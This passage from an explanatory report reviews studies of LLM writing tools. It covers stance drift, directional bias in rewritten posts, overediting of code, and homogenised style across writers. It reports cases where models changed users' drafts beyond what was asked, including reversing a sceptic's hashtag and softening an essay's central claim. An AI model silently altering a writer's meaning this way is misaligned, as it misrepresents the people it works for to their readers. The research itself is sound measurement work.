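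All three models changed the style in the same direction on all 13 of his measures. When asked to improve a story, they cut contractions by 31% on average and used longer words and more varied vocabulary. First-person pronouns fell by 9%, far less than pronouns fell in the essay study. The two studies' texts and instructions differed too much to attribute this gap to better models, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that the older figures hold.

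Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The instruction limited additions, such as emotional words, more than removals, such as first-person pronouns. The rewrites also used fewer words like "because" and "therefore", even with this instruction. Removing "because" can turn a claim that one thing caused another into a claim that both happened.

The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the request. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than half as much as Gemini did. Even when asked to preserve the voice, Gemini changed the stories more than GPT-5.4 did when asked simply to improve them.

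Tests on computer code show a similar spread. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models programs with a known small bug, so the smallest correct repair was known. Many models fixed the bug but rewrote much of the surrounding code. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, produced a working program 82% of the time, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7, which combined high accuracy with small edits. Code isn't prose, but the result shows that capable models can make restrained edits but don't always do so. Testers could use the same method on a grammar button by planting errors in correct text and checking whether the tool restores the original.

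Neither study compared the models with people revising the same texts, so the evidence for the essay study's main comparison still comes from the older, smaller models. A tester with access to ArgRewrite-v2 could repeat that comparison on a current model, leave out the feedback when giving the grammar instruction, and have people read the conclusions.

### Asking for comments instead of a rewrite

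The light users in the money study suggest one way writers can get help from an LLM without letting it rewrite their sentences. If the LLM only comments on a draft and the writer makes every change herself, it can't delete "at least not yet" without her noticing.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) strictly limited how AI could help people revise. They asked 198 people to write two emails, one about a wrong order and one about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote each draft alone, then had to get at least two rounds of feedback from GPT-5.4 mini before submitting a final version. The model could point out problems, ask questions, explain grammar and suggest single words or short phrases. Naveed and Fain instructed it not to rewrite the draft or supply new paragraphs, and told it that "The participant must make all revisions themselves."

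People made moderate changes, adding about 7 to 15 words on average, depending on the version of the assistant. The edit distance between their first and final drafts was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the maximum. An LLM grader that didn't know which draft was which scored the final emails about 0.3 points higher than the first drafts on a five-point scale.

The gain is small, and the comments may not have caused all of it. Every participant received AI feedback, so nobody knows how much the emails would have improved if people had only reread them. No group received an AI rewrite, and nobody checked whether the final emails said what their writers meant. So the experiment shows that people can use an assistant that only comments, but not that such an assistant preserves meaning better than one that rewrites.

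The rule against rewriting needs to be explicit because ordinary chatbots tend to rewrite when asked for advice. One light user in the money study wrote in a draft that "money is not needed for happiness" and asked the LLM how to make the draft clearer. The LLM gave general advice and replacement sentences, one of which called money "not strictly necessary", and the finished essay used that wording. The study counts this person as a light user, although the LLM had softened one of the essay's main claims.

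Comments can also influence what a writer decides to say, especially if they always question the same side of an argument. And they demand more of the writer. Someone working in a second language may know that a sentence is unclear but be unable to fix it. She might do better with two or three wordings of that sentence and a note on how they differ in meaning.

An assistant could help the nurse just by asking whether "at least not yet" means that she expects the policy to improve, and what would make it fair. She might then add that night staff need more notice of rota changes. The email would be clearer than the original, and the new claim would come from her.

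## Checking whether the writer's stance survives

A rewrite can stay on topic and keep every fact but still make the writer sound more hostile or more enthusiastic than she is. Stance tests measure only this kind of change, so they can score each text on a simple scale from "against" to "in favour" and compare thousands of rewrites at once.

A tool can get stance wrong in two ways. It might have a directional bias, meaning that it shifts many texts, on average, towards the same side of an issue, for example by making complaints about night shifts milder and praise for them warmer. Or it might strengthen mild opinions on both sides, which barely moves the average but makes many people sound more certain than they are. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured directional bias by scoring posts before and after an LLM edited them. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured how often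 a stance survives when one LLM call writes an argument for it and another reads the argument.

### Scoring posts before and after an edit

Tsirtsis and colleagues imitated a button for improving posts, which LinkedIn offered for more than two years and then withdrew. They used tweets from SemEval-2016, a public dataset that people had labelled by stance. The topics were abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. For each topic, they took up to 200 tweets in favour and 200 against.

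Nine LLMs edited the posts. Their standing instructions were to make each post clear and concise while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". The user's request was worded three ways, asking the model to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging. Each model wrote five versions of each post per wording, so a topic with 400 posts produced 6,000 rewrites per model.

A program then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour):

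1. Convert the labelled human posts on the topic into embeddings, then average the "in favour" posts and the "against" posts separately.
2. Convert the new text into an embedding and calculate its similarity to each average.
3. Turn the two similarities into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this with five embedding models and average the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.62 to the "in favour" average and 0.58 to the "against" average. With a scaling setting of 0.05, its score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.04/0.05)), or about 0.69. If an edit changes the similarities to 0.64 and 0.56, the score rises to 0.83. The bias is the score after the edit minus the score before it, which is +0.14 in this example.

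Tsirtsis and colleagues give their most detailed results for gemma-3-12b-it, a small open model from Google. On average, it moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models behaved similarly, apart from a few combinations of model and topic that showed no clear bias. A shift like this can matter on a platform with millions of users even if it is too small for any one user to notice. The researchers also model how it might spread through a network.

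One writer wrote bitterly that trying "to make this world a better place for everyone makes me ugly", with the hashtag #feminist. Llama 3.1 8B returned a post that began "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive" and described its narrator as "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

Other edits reversed the writer's position. A climate sceptic wrote "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", followed by #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B missed the sarcasm, added a claim about "new research" and changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.97.

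### Does the bias match the model's own opinions?

The researchers also had the models complete a sentence beginning "Regarding {topic}, I believe that" and scored the completions the same way. Models whose completions were more supportive of a topic tended to shift posts further in its favour, with a correlation of 0.41. The completion scores therefore account for roughly a sixth of the variation in bias (0.41² is about 0.17).

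Even that may be too high, because the same classifiers scored both the opinions and the edits. If they misclassify typical LLM prose about feminism as support, both scores rise. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to shift users' posts against it. So a company can't show that its rewriting button is neutral by asking the model for its views.

### Posts that changed sides

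The main analysis includes only rewrites that the classifiers placed on the same side as the original. The researchers reason that a user would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts her. That may be true of the climate post, but participants in Röttger and colleagues' study left most AI-generated paragraphs unedited, so users would probably share some rewrites that reverse their stance.

The excluded posts are in an appendix. The table shows how often rewrites changed sides for gemma-3-12b-it and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine.

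| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

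The main analysis therefore leaves out about three fifths of Gemma's rewrites of posts opposing feminism and almost none of its rewrites of supportive posts. These exclusions remove the largest shifts, so they probably make the bias look smaller than it was. When the researchers put the excluded posts back, their conclusions stayed the same.

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the writer's stance much less often. Some of its small percentages may be measurement error, since the classifiers labeled only 87% of the human posts correctly. But random errors would not produce the result for feminism, where the rate was 18.8% in one direction and 0.9% in the other.

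### Enthusiasm or support?

The score measures how confidently the classifiers place a text on the "in favour" side, not how strongly the text supports a position. The bitter feminist already supported feminism, and her rewritten post, though more cheerful and easier to classify, doesn't obviously support it more.

Clearer wording alone can't explain the directional bias, because it would raise the scores of supportive posts and lower those of opposing posts, and the two effects would roughly cancel across a balanced sample. A more cheerful tone could explain it. If the classifiers treat cheerfulness as a sign of support, an LLM that makes every post more upbeat will seem to make every post more supportive.

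Stance classifiers can rely too much on emotional wording. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) found this in its own models, particularly when the researchers added negative words to a supportive text. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes a similar bias in LLMs used to detect stance.

Tone probably isn't the whole explanation. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) reports that about 35% of the supportive SemEval tweets were positive in tone, compared with 33% of the opposing ones. These figures combine all the topics, though, so tone could still be a clue on some of them.

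The results on the death penalty are better evidence. In a second task, Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models turn one-sentence arguments into posts on eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. All nine models turned arguments for the death penalty into posts against it far more often than the reverse. For Gemma, the rates were 21.8% and 0.3%. A classifier that only detected enthusiasm would be unlikely to produce this result.

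The researchers also told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views of varying strength. As the instruction became more liberal, the bias towards Clinton rose and the bias towards Trump fell. The scores therefore respond to political slant, but this doesn't show how much of the ordinary shift comes from tone. To find out, people would have to read the rewritten posts and judge their stance, which nobody did in this study.

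One of the three requests was to make the post "more engaging", and a user who asks for that may well want a livelier version. The published averages combine all three requests, so they don't show how much bias a plain request for polish would cause.

Average bias can also hide large changes. If a tool moved every supportive post from 0.9 to 0.7 and every opposing post from 0.1 to 0.3, its average bias would be zero. Heavy LLM use seemed to have a similar effect in the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, where neutral opinions replaced those on both sides.

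### Writing from a stance and reading it back

Liu and colleagues measured the share of stances that come through unchanged, which reveals changes that such an average can hide. They took 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and gave an LLM one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. The LLM wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance without naming it. In a separate call, the same model read the argument and chose which of the five stances it expressed.

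Each model produced 100 arguments for every stance on every proposition, which makes 56,000 arguments. The **stance preservation rate** is the average probability that the stance read from the argument matches the one assigned. Random guessing would score 0.2.

None of the nine models scored above 0.7. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.686, closely followed by Llama 3.3 70B with 0.683, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst with 0.438. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.593, and its results for the separate stances show why:

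| Assigned stance | Read back correctly | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | Very few errors |
| Agree | 0.147 | Read as "agree strongly" (0.777) |
| Neutral | 0.703 | Read as taking a side (0.297) |
| Disagree | 0.136 | Read as "disagree strongly" (0.863) |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | Read as agreeing (0.011) |

The overall rate is the average of the five:

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

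Strong opinions almost always survived, but about six in seven moderate ones did not. Most of those became the strong version of the same opinion.

Liu and colleagues call any such change stance drift, and most of it follows three patterns. In **polarisation**, a moderate stance becomes a strong stance on the same side. In **flipping**, a stance moves to the opposite side. In **deviation from neutrality**, a neutral stance becomes an opinion. For GPT-5.4, polarisation made up 32.8% of all outcomes, deviation from neutrality 5.9% and flipping 1.8%. Polarisation was the most common pattern in every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Gemma model, which both flipped stances more often than they polarised them.

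The nurse's email would count as polarisation, because the rewrite called the policy "unfair", which turned her mild disagreement into strong disagreement. The test by Tsirtsis and colleagues would record at most a small shift towards "against", and an equally exaggerated message from a supporter of the policy could cancel that shift out.

If only changes of side count as failures, GPT-5.4's default score rises from 0.593 to about 0.92, because about four fifths of its errors changed only the strength of the opinion. The 0.593 rate also gives equal weight to all five stances, but a tool's users may not be evenly spread across them. If 10% of users held each of the strong views, 30% held each of the moderate views and 20% were neutral, GPT-5.4 would preserve the stance only about 42% of the time. A tester should therefore ask for the five separate rates and weight them by how common each stance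 is among the tool's expected users.

### Remedies that were tried

Liu and colleagues first tried several simple remedies on GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.570 without them. To test whether the order of the options was misleading the model, they shuffled the options five times and averaged the answers, which gave 0.569. Adding worked examples gave 0.573, and having the model choose a stance in words before converting it to a letter gave 0.559.

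They also tried reflection, telling the model to check its work before answering. The writer had to compare its argument with the assigned stance and revise the argument if the two didn't match, and the reader had to check its choice against the argument. GPT-4o mini's score rose only to 0.586.

With GPT-5.4, they also rephrased the reflection instruction so that the model took the perspective of an impartial reviewer. They then raised its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

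| GPT-5.4 configuration | Preservation rate | Polarisation | Flipping | Deviation from neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| Reflection | 0.613 | 0.283 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| Reflection as an impartial reviewer | 0.637 | 0.240 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| The same, with medium reasoning effort | 0.775 | 0.119 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

Without the extra reasoning, reflection replaced some exaggeration with reversals. The share of "agree" arguments that came back as disagreement rose from about 8% to 25%. Adding the reasoning nearly eliminated these reversals and gave the best rate in the study, 77.5%. The rates for "agree" and "disagree" rose to 72.2% and 66.6%. For the imagined users above, most of whom hold moderate views, the overall rate would rise from 42% to about 73%.

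However, GPT-5.4 preserved a neutral stance less often with the full remedy (61% of the time) than by default (70%). A company that chose this configuration for its higher average would help writers with mild opinions but serve neutral writers less well.

The researchers didn't try medium reasoning without reflection, so the reasoning alone may account for most of the gain. In the experiment, the model could reflect by comparing its argument with a stated stance, but someone who presses "improve" in an ordinary writing tool supplies only a draft. If the model misreads the draft, it will check its rewrite against the wrong stance.

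### Was the mistake in the writing or the reading?

When a reader identifies the wrong stance, either the argument didn't express the writer's stance clearly or the reader misjudged the argument. When someone is emailing a person, the writing tool is at fault only in the first case.

To separate writing errors from reading errors, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. They counted a writing error if most readers saw a different stance from the one assigned, and a reading error if GPT-5.4 labelled the argument with a different stance from the one most readers saw, so an argument could have both.

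| Assigned stance | Writing errors (of 20) | Reading errors (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

Altogether there were 26 writing errors and 53 reading errors. When told to agree mildly that AI should be abandoned, GPT-5.4 argued the opposite every time. One of these arguments begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." People recognised all 20 of the arguments for "disagree" as moderate, but GPT-5.4 itself read every one as strong disagreement.

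On this proposition, the polarisation of "disagree" came entirely from the LLM reader. Nobody has checked whether the same is true of the other 111 propositions. If it is, the main finding is more about LLMs exaggerating what they read than about LLMs writing exaggerated arguments. This proposition is also unusual, because GPT-5.4 reversed "agree" in all 20 of these arguments but in only about 8% of cases across all the propositions. Perhaps models tend to avoid arguing for abandoning AI, or perhaps they have difficulty expressing only mild support for a ban. The researchers noticed that models often reversed the stance when a proposition contained words like "ban".

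The human study also didn't test the best remedy, which added reflection and reasoning to both steps, because people read only arguments from the default configuration. The rise to 0.775 could therefore come mostly from better reading, in which case the emails people receive would be no more faithful than before.

Misreadings still matter when the recipient also uses AI. If the nurse's manager has an LLM summarise his inbox, the summary could present her mild objection as a strong one even if her own writing tool had changed nothing. This would be a fault in the manager's tool, so a company testing a rewriting button should count it separately.

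The test also gives the LLM no draft to edit. It resembles the common case where someone asks an LLM to write an email saying that she is mildly against a policy. It provides much less evidence about editing, where the writer has already chosen words such as "at least not yet" and the tool only has to leave them alone.

### Testing a tool on the user's own drafts

A better test would start with real drafts, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, and keep the five levels of stance that Liu and colleagues used. It would also need the writer's own account of what she thinks, which neither study had.

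Readers' judgments are a poor substitute for the writer's own account of their stance. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared the tweets of 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines. The researchers who labelled the tweets usually recognised a clear position, but almost never recognised when someone's survey answers were neutral. Part of the mismatch came from the survey categories, which, for example, counted people who were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral. Even so, a test that relies only on readers will tend to miss people in the middle, whose stance LLMs also have trouble preserving.

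The tester should therefore ask each writer to write down the claim at issue and mark how much she agrees with it on the five-point scale before she sees any rewrite. The nurse might write "The new policy is fair to night staff" and mark "disagree". Readers who don't know which text is which then rate both her draft and the rewrite.

Rating the draft matters because people misread unedited text too. The tool has changed how readers see the nurse's position if they rate her draft as "disagree" and the rewrite as "disagree strongly", but not if they rate both as "disagree strongly". A rewrite can also bring readers closer to what the writer meant, which is what someone with a clumsy draft in a second language needs, so the test shouldn't count every change as a fault.

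Each text needs several readers. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM can rate the rest if its ratings match people's on a sample, but the sample has to include subtle changes, which writers are most likely to overlook. In Kaliutau's experiment, the LLM judges rejected every passage that flatly contradicted the original, but without a checklist they approved about half of the reworded passages in which one claim had subtly changed.

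The drafts should cover all five stances on each topic and include matched pairs. For example, one nurse might write that the policy isn't fair, "at least not yet", and another that it is fair, "at least for now". A tool that strengthens both messages is polarising, while one that softens the complaint and strengthens the praise has a directional bias, which a hospital that bought the tool might be reluctant to report.

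The results should include the share of rewrites that changed stance at all, the share that changed sides and the average direction of change. The average isn't enough on its own because opposite changes can cancel out. When Belem and colleagues told five LLMs to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty, increases and decreases in certainty came roughly into balance, but about 40% of the rewrites still sounded more or less certain than the original.

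A small test can miss a fairly common fault. If a tool changes the stance of 5% of drafts, the chance of seeing no changes in 60 drafts is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Ruling out a fault that common takes roughly 60 drafts for each of the five stances, or 300 in all. Collecting them takes some effort, but a company that already has people rating its rewrites for fluency could ask them about stance too.

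A tool could also run a simpler check each time someone uses it. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second program compare each rewrite with the original and reject any that sound more or less certain. A similar check could work for stance. If every version were stronger than the nurse's draft, the tool could show her the closest one and ask whether she means that the policy is unfair.

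## Measuring whether many writers come to sound alike

Stance tests compare each rewrite with its own draft, so a tool can pass them all and still make many writers sound more alike. This is homogenisation, a reduction in the differences between texts by different writers, so it can't be detected from a single text. It can happen even when each rewrite is clear and faithful and each writer is right to prefer it to her draft.

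In 2024, Doshi and Hauser gave some people story ideas from an LLM. As *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) sums up the result, the individual stories got better but also more similar to one another. According to *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), evaluations still often compare one AI text with one human text, which can't show whether a group of writers has converged.

### Four nurses and one tool

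Suppose four nurses each email their manager about the night shifts. A program scores the complexity of each email from 0 to 10, based on features such as sentence structure and varied vocabulary. Then one writing tool polishes all four emails.

| Writer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 6 |

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The edit halves the variance, from (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 to (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, although no single email looks any worse.

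If the tool had instead added one point to every score, the average would also have risen to 6, but the variance would have stayed at 5. A shift that everyone shares is different from convergence, and several of the studies below measure a mixture of the two.

Percentages for variance also sound larger than the change a reader might notice. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, falls 29% here, from 2.24 to 1.58.

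### Trends since ChatGPT's release

The largest study is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts and uses most of them to track a trend over time: 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from arXiv, where researchers post their work.

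The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated, for each month, how much the scores varied between texts.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the variance fell in all three collections. On Patch it dropped at once and then declined gradually. The Reddit stories and the abstracts showed no clear immediate drop, but their variance fell more steeply in the following months. The abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018, and the monthly decline in their variance nearly tripled after the release.

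Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the amount of AI-written text, as estimated by a detector, predicted later falls in variance. It did for Reddit and arXiv but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month's variance, which meant estimating about 41 quantities from roughly 62 months of data.

All of this is correlational. The people posting on these sites and the topics they write about may have changed over the same years. The detector also works best on text that an LLM wrote outright, so the trend is weak evidence about people who write their own drafts and have an LLM polish them.

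Word counts show a related change. Earlier studies found that words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific English after 2022. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked beyond English. It gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared the model's continuations with the journalists'. In up to 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'.

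Juzek then tracked the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common in the news on average, while comparison words that the model and the journalists used equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including Romanian (up 89%), and less common in eight, including Persian (down 33%).

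The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek could not control for this. Many of the words were also rising slightly before ChatGPT, so LLMs may have sped up an existing trend. And a word can spread without making writers more alike in other ways. Juzek says the results don't show that languages are becoming more similar overall, and cites a study of English news that found more LLM-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

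### Having LLMs rewrite the same texts

An experiment can show what the tool itself does. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them using 12 requests. The table shows how the variance of the complexity scores changed for two of these requests, calculated from the rounded variances in the paper. "Rephrase" was a request only to rephrase the text, while "grammar" was a request for the best syntax and grammar and any other necessary revisions.

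| Model and request | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

Ten of the 12 results here are statistically significant falls. The paper's summary gives the range of significant falls as 21% to 50%, but the 18% fall is also significant. The 16% fall for Gemini could be due to chance. In the remaining case, the abstracts became more varied, though the evidence is borderline.

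This is much better evidence than the trend, because it compares the same texts before and after revision. But all three models are old, and the "grammar" request encourages far more changes than a grammar button should make. The study also didn't include a group of texts revised by human editors, who might have reduced the variance too.

Newer models have the same tendency. In van Nuenen's experiment with personal stories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variance of 78% of the 58 measures of style, with a median reduction of 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced it for 74% and GPT-5.4 for 60%. The rewrites removed far more contractions from transcripts of speech than from stories that were already fairly formal, which made the two kinds of text more alike.

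Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone. The method correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Some of the failures may come from a shift in style that all the rewrites shared, since a rewrite whose style has changed a lot can end up closer to someone else's original than to its own.

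### Similar meaning, different conclusion

Sourati and colleagues report that the rewrites kept the originals' meaning. They compared the embedding of each original with that of its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) presents this as a sign that the LLMs largely maintained the original meaning. Yet Abdulhai and colleagues found rewritten essays whose conclusions had changed or reversed.

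Both findings can be true. Unlike opinion essays, stories and abstracts rarely end with a verdict that a rewrite could soften. The instructions also differed. A model asked to rephrase a text has less room to change it than one asked to revise an essay using an expert's comments or to develop the essay's ideas.

The measures also differ. Sourati and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model, Abdulhai and colleagues used others, and each model has its own range of scores. A score of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing what score the same model gives two unrelated texts.

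Two texts can get a high similarity score even when one reverses the other's claim. If a tool deletes the word "not" from an email of 100 different words, the word counts of the two versions still have a cosine similarity of 99/√(100 × 99), or about 0.995. Embeddings capture more than word counts, but they can be almost as insensitive to a single word.

Four of the researchers checked some of the rewrites by rating 20 pairs of Reddit texts for similarity of information, averaging 2.97 out of 3. That makes wholesale changes of content unlikely. But if 5% of rewrites changed something important, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 36% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that the LLMs kept the topic and most of the content, but weak evidence that they kept every claim.

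### Losing the clues to who wrote a text

People's writing contains faint clues to their age, background and personality. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess such traits from original texts, including US congressional speeches, student essays and Facebook posts, then tested the classifiers on LLM rewrites. Their F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, fell by about six points on average.

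The classifiers were never much better than guessing, so a drop of six points is larger than it sounds. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of their advantage over guessing disappeared.

| Trait | Random guessing | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
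| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

This doesn't prove that the writers had become harder to tell apart. The researchers trained the classifiers on unedited text, so a style change common to all the rewrites could cause errors even if every difference between writers survived. The classifiers' predictions were also more one-sided on the rewrites, for example labelling Republicans as Democrats, which is what a shared shift would produce.

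The study also reports that rewriting broke known links between words and traits, but some of the changes were slight. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, crossing from just significant to just short of significance. The link between gender and negative emotion words weakened by nearly two thirds, while the link between neuroticism and those words remained intact.

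A writer's first language also leaves clues in their writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with an LLM weakened these clues by more than they had changed between the years before and after LLMs arrived. The paper treats this weakening as an upper bound, because researchers don't put every abstract through the same model.

### Indian and American writers

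An experiment with live writers avoids some of these problems. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. One was about a favourite food, one about a favourite celebrity, one about a favourite festival, and the last was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

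The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To see which group was moving towards the other, the researchers compared each group using AI with the other group writing alone. Indians using AI moved towards the Americans' natural style about twice as much as Americans using AI moved towards the Indians' (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12).

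They also trained two classifiers to tell Indian from American writers, one on texts written with AI and one on texts written without it. Because the classifiers were trained separately, a change in style shared by both groups of writers can't explain a difference in accuracy. Accuracy was 90.6% without AI and 83.5% with it. On the emails alone, which mention no festivals or dishes, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who wrote with AI were Indian.

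Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change. The suggestions reduced the number of errors flagged by a grammar checker by similar amounts in both groups, and the reduction among Indians was small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the lost detail is visible in individual texts. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who had AI help, wrote of a time "filled with happiness and warmth". GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian writing without AI chose sushi, while three texts that Indians wrote with AI named it, though numbers that small prove little.

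The experiment is too small to show precisely how large the effect is. The similarity test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so its very strong statistical significance is misleading. The classifiers' results are statistically weaker but more believable. The writers were accepting new text from the tool, which supplied about half of the Indian participants' wording, so the result applies more to autocomplete than to tools that polish existing text.

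### How large is the effect overall?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) provides the broadest estimate, pooling 61 effects from 19 studies of people doing creative work with and without AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a piece made with AI would be closer to other people's work than a piece made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

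That is a small effect, and it varied by task. It was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as thinking of uses for a paperclip. A few studies suggest that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, but Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, notes that this part of the analysis is based on little data.

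The pooled studies include designs and lists of ideas as well as writing, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when people have their emails edited. Here it mainly shows that the effect appears across many experiments and that an alarming result from any one of them may not be typical.

### The case for more standard prose

A fall in variance isn't always a loss. In the example of the four nurses, most of the fall came from Ana, whose score rose from 2 to 4. If her draft was hard to follow, her manager now has a better chance of understanding it and might not miss the difference between Ana's style and Dev's. In the study by Da Silva and colleagues, LLM editing helped the weakest scientific abstracts in the same way, though it harmed the best.

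The evidence that students and second-language writers benefit is fairly good. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura et al., 2026) describes a trial with 150 Chinese university students in which those using ChatGPT wrote better than those using an older automated tool or neither. In another trial, with 459 German secondary students, feedback from GPT-3.5 improved students' revisions and motivation. Agarwal and colleagues found that autocomplete cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Still, although the Chinese students' scores rose, their image of themselves as future writers of English weakened.

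Writing was also becoming standardised long before LLMs. Schools teach pupils to structure essays similarly, and newspapers give their reporters a house style. The abstracts that Sourati and colleagues studied were already converging in 2018. Standardisation is useful in a hospital ward's handover notes, because a nurse arriving for the night shift wants to find the patient's medication without getting used to a colleague's prose.

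Removing clues to a writer's identity from her text can also protect her. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that it makes surveillance and discrimination harder. A nurse who wanted to complain anonymously about night shifts might welcome a tool that removed her distinctive phrases.

But a house style applies to one publication, and its writers know about it. An LLM can edit a news report, a complaint and a letter of condolence toward much the same style, often without listing the habits it removes. Standard prose is easiest to justify when readers need to find information quickly and the writer has chosen it. It is harder to justify in personal stories, and in the Diwali essays, where the lost details were much of what the writer had to say.

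### Can a tool restore the variety?

Inoshita and colleagues tested whether the wording of a request affects how similar revised essays become. They had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays under three instructions: improve the essay, strengthen its structure in specified ways, or rewrite it freely. GPT-5 then scored the structure of each essay. The variance in how well the essays held together fell by 70% to 78%, but the number of perspectives they considered varied more. The depth of their arguments also varied more when the instructions were more specific.

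Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI. That is plausible, but more variety in the finished essays doesn't mean the students' own differences survived. The structural request was to add counterarguments and rebuttals. If the model invented different ones for different essays, the variance would rise, but the new arguments would be the model's.

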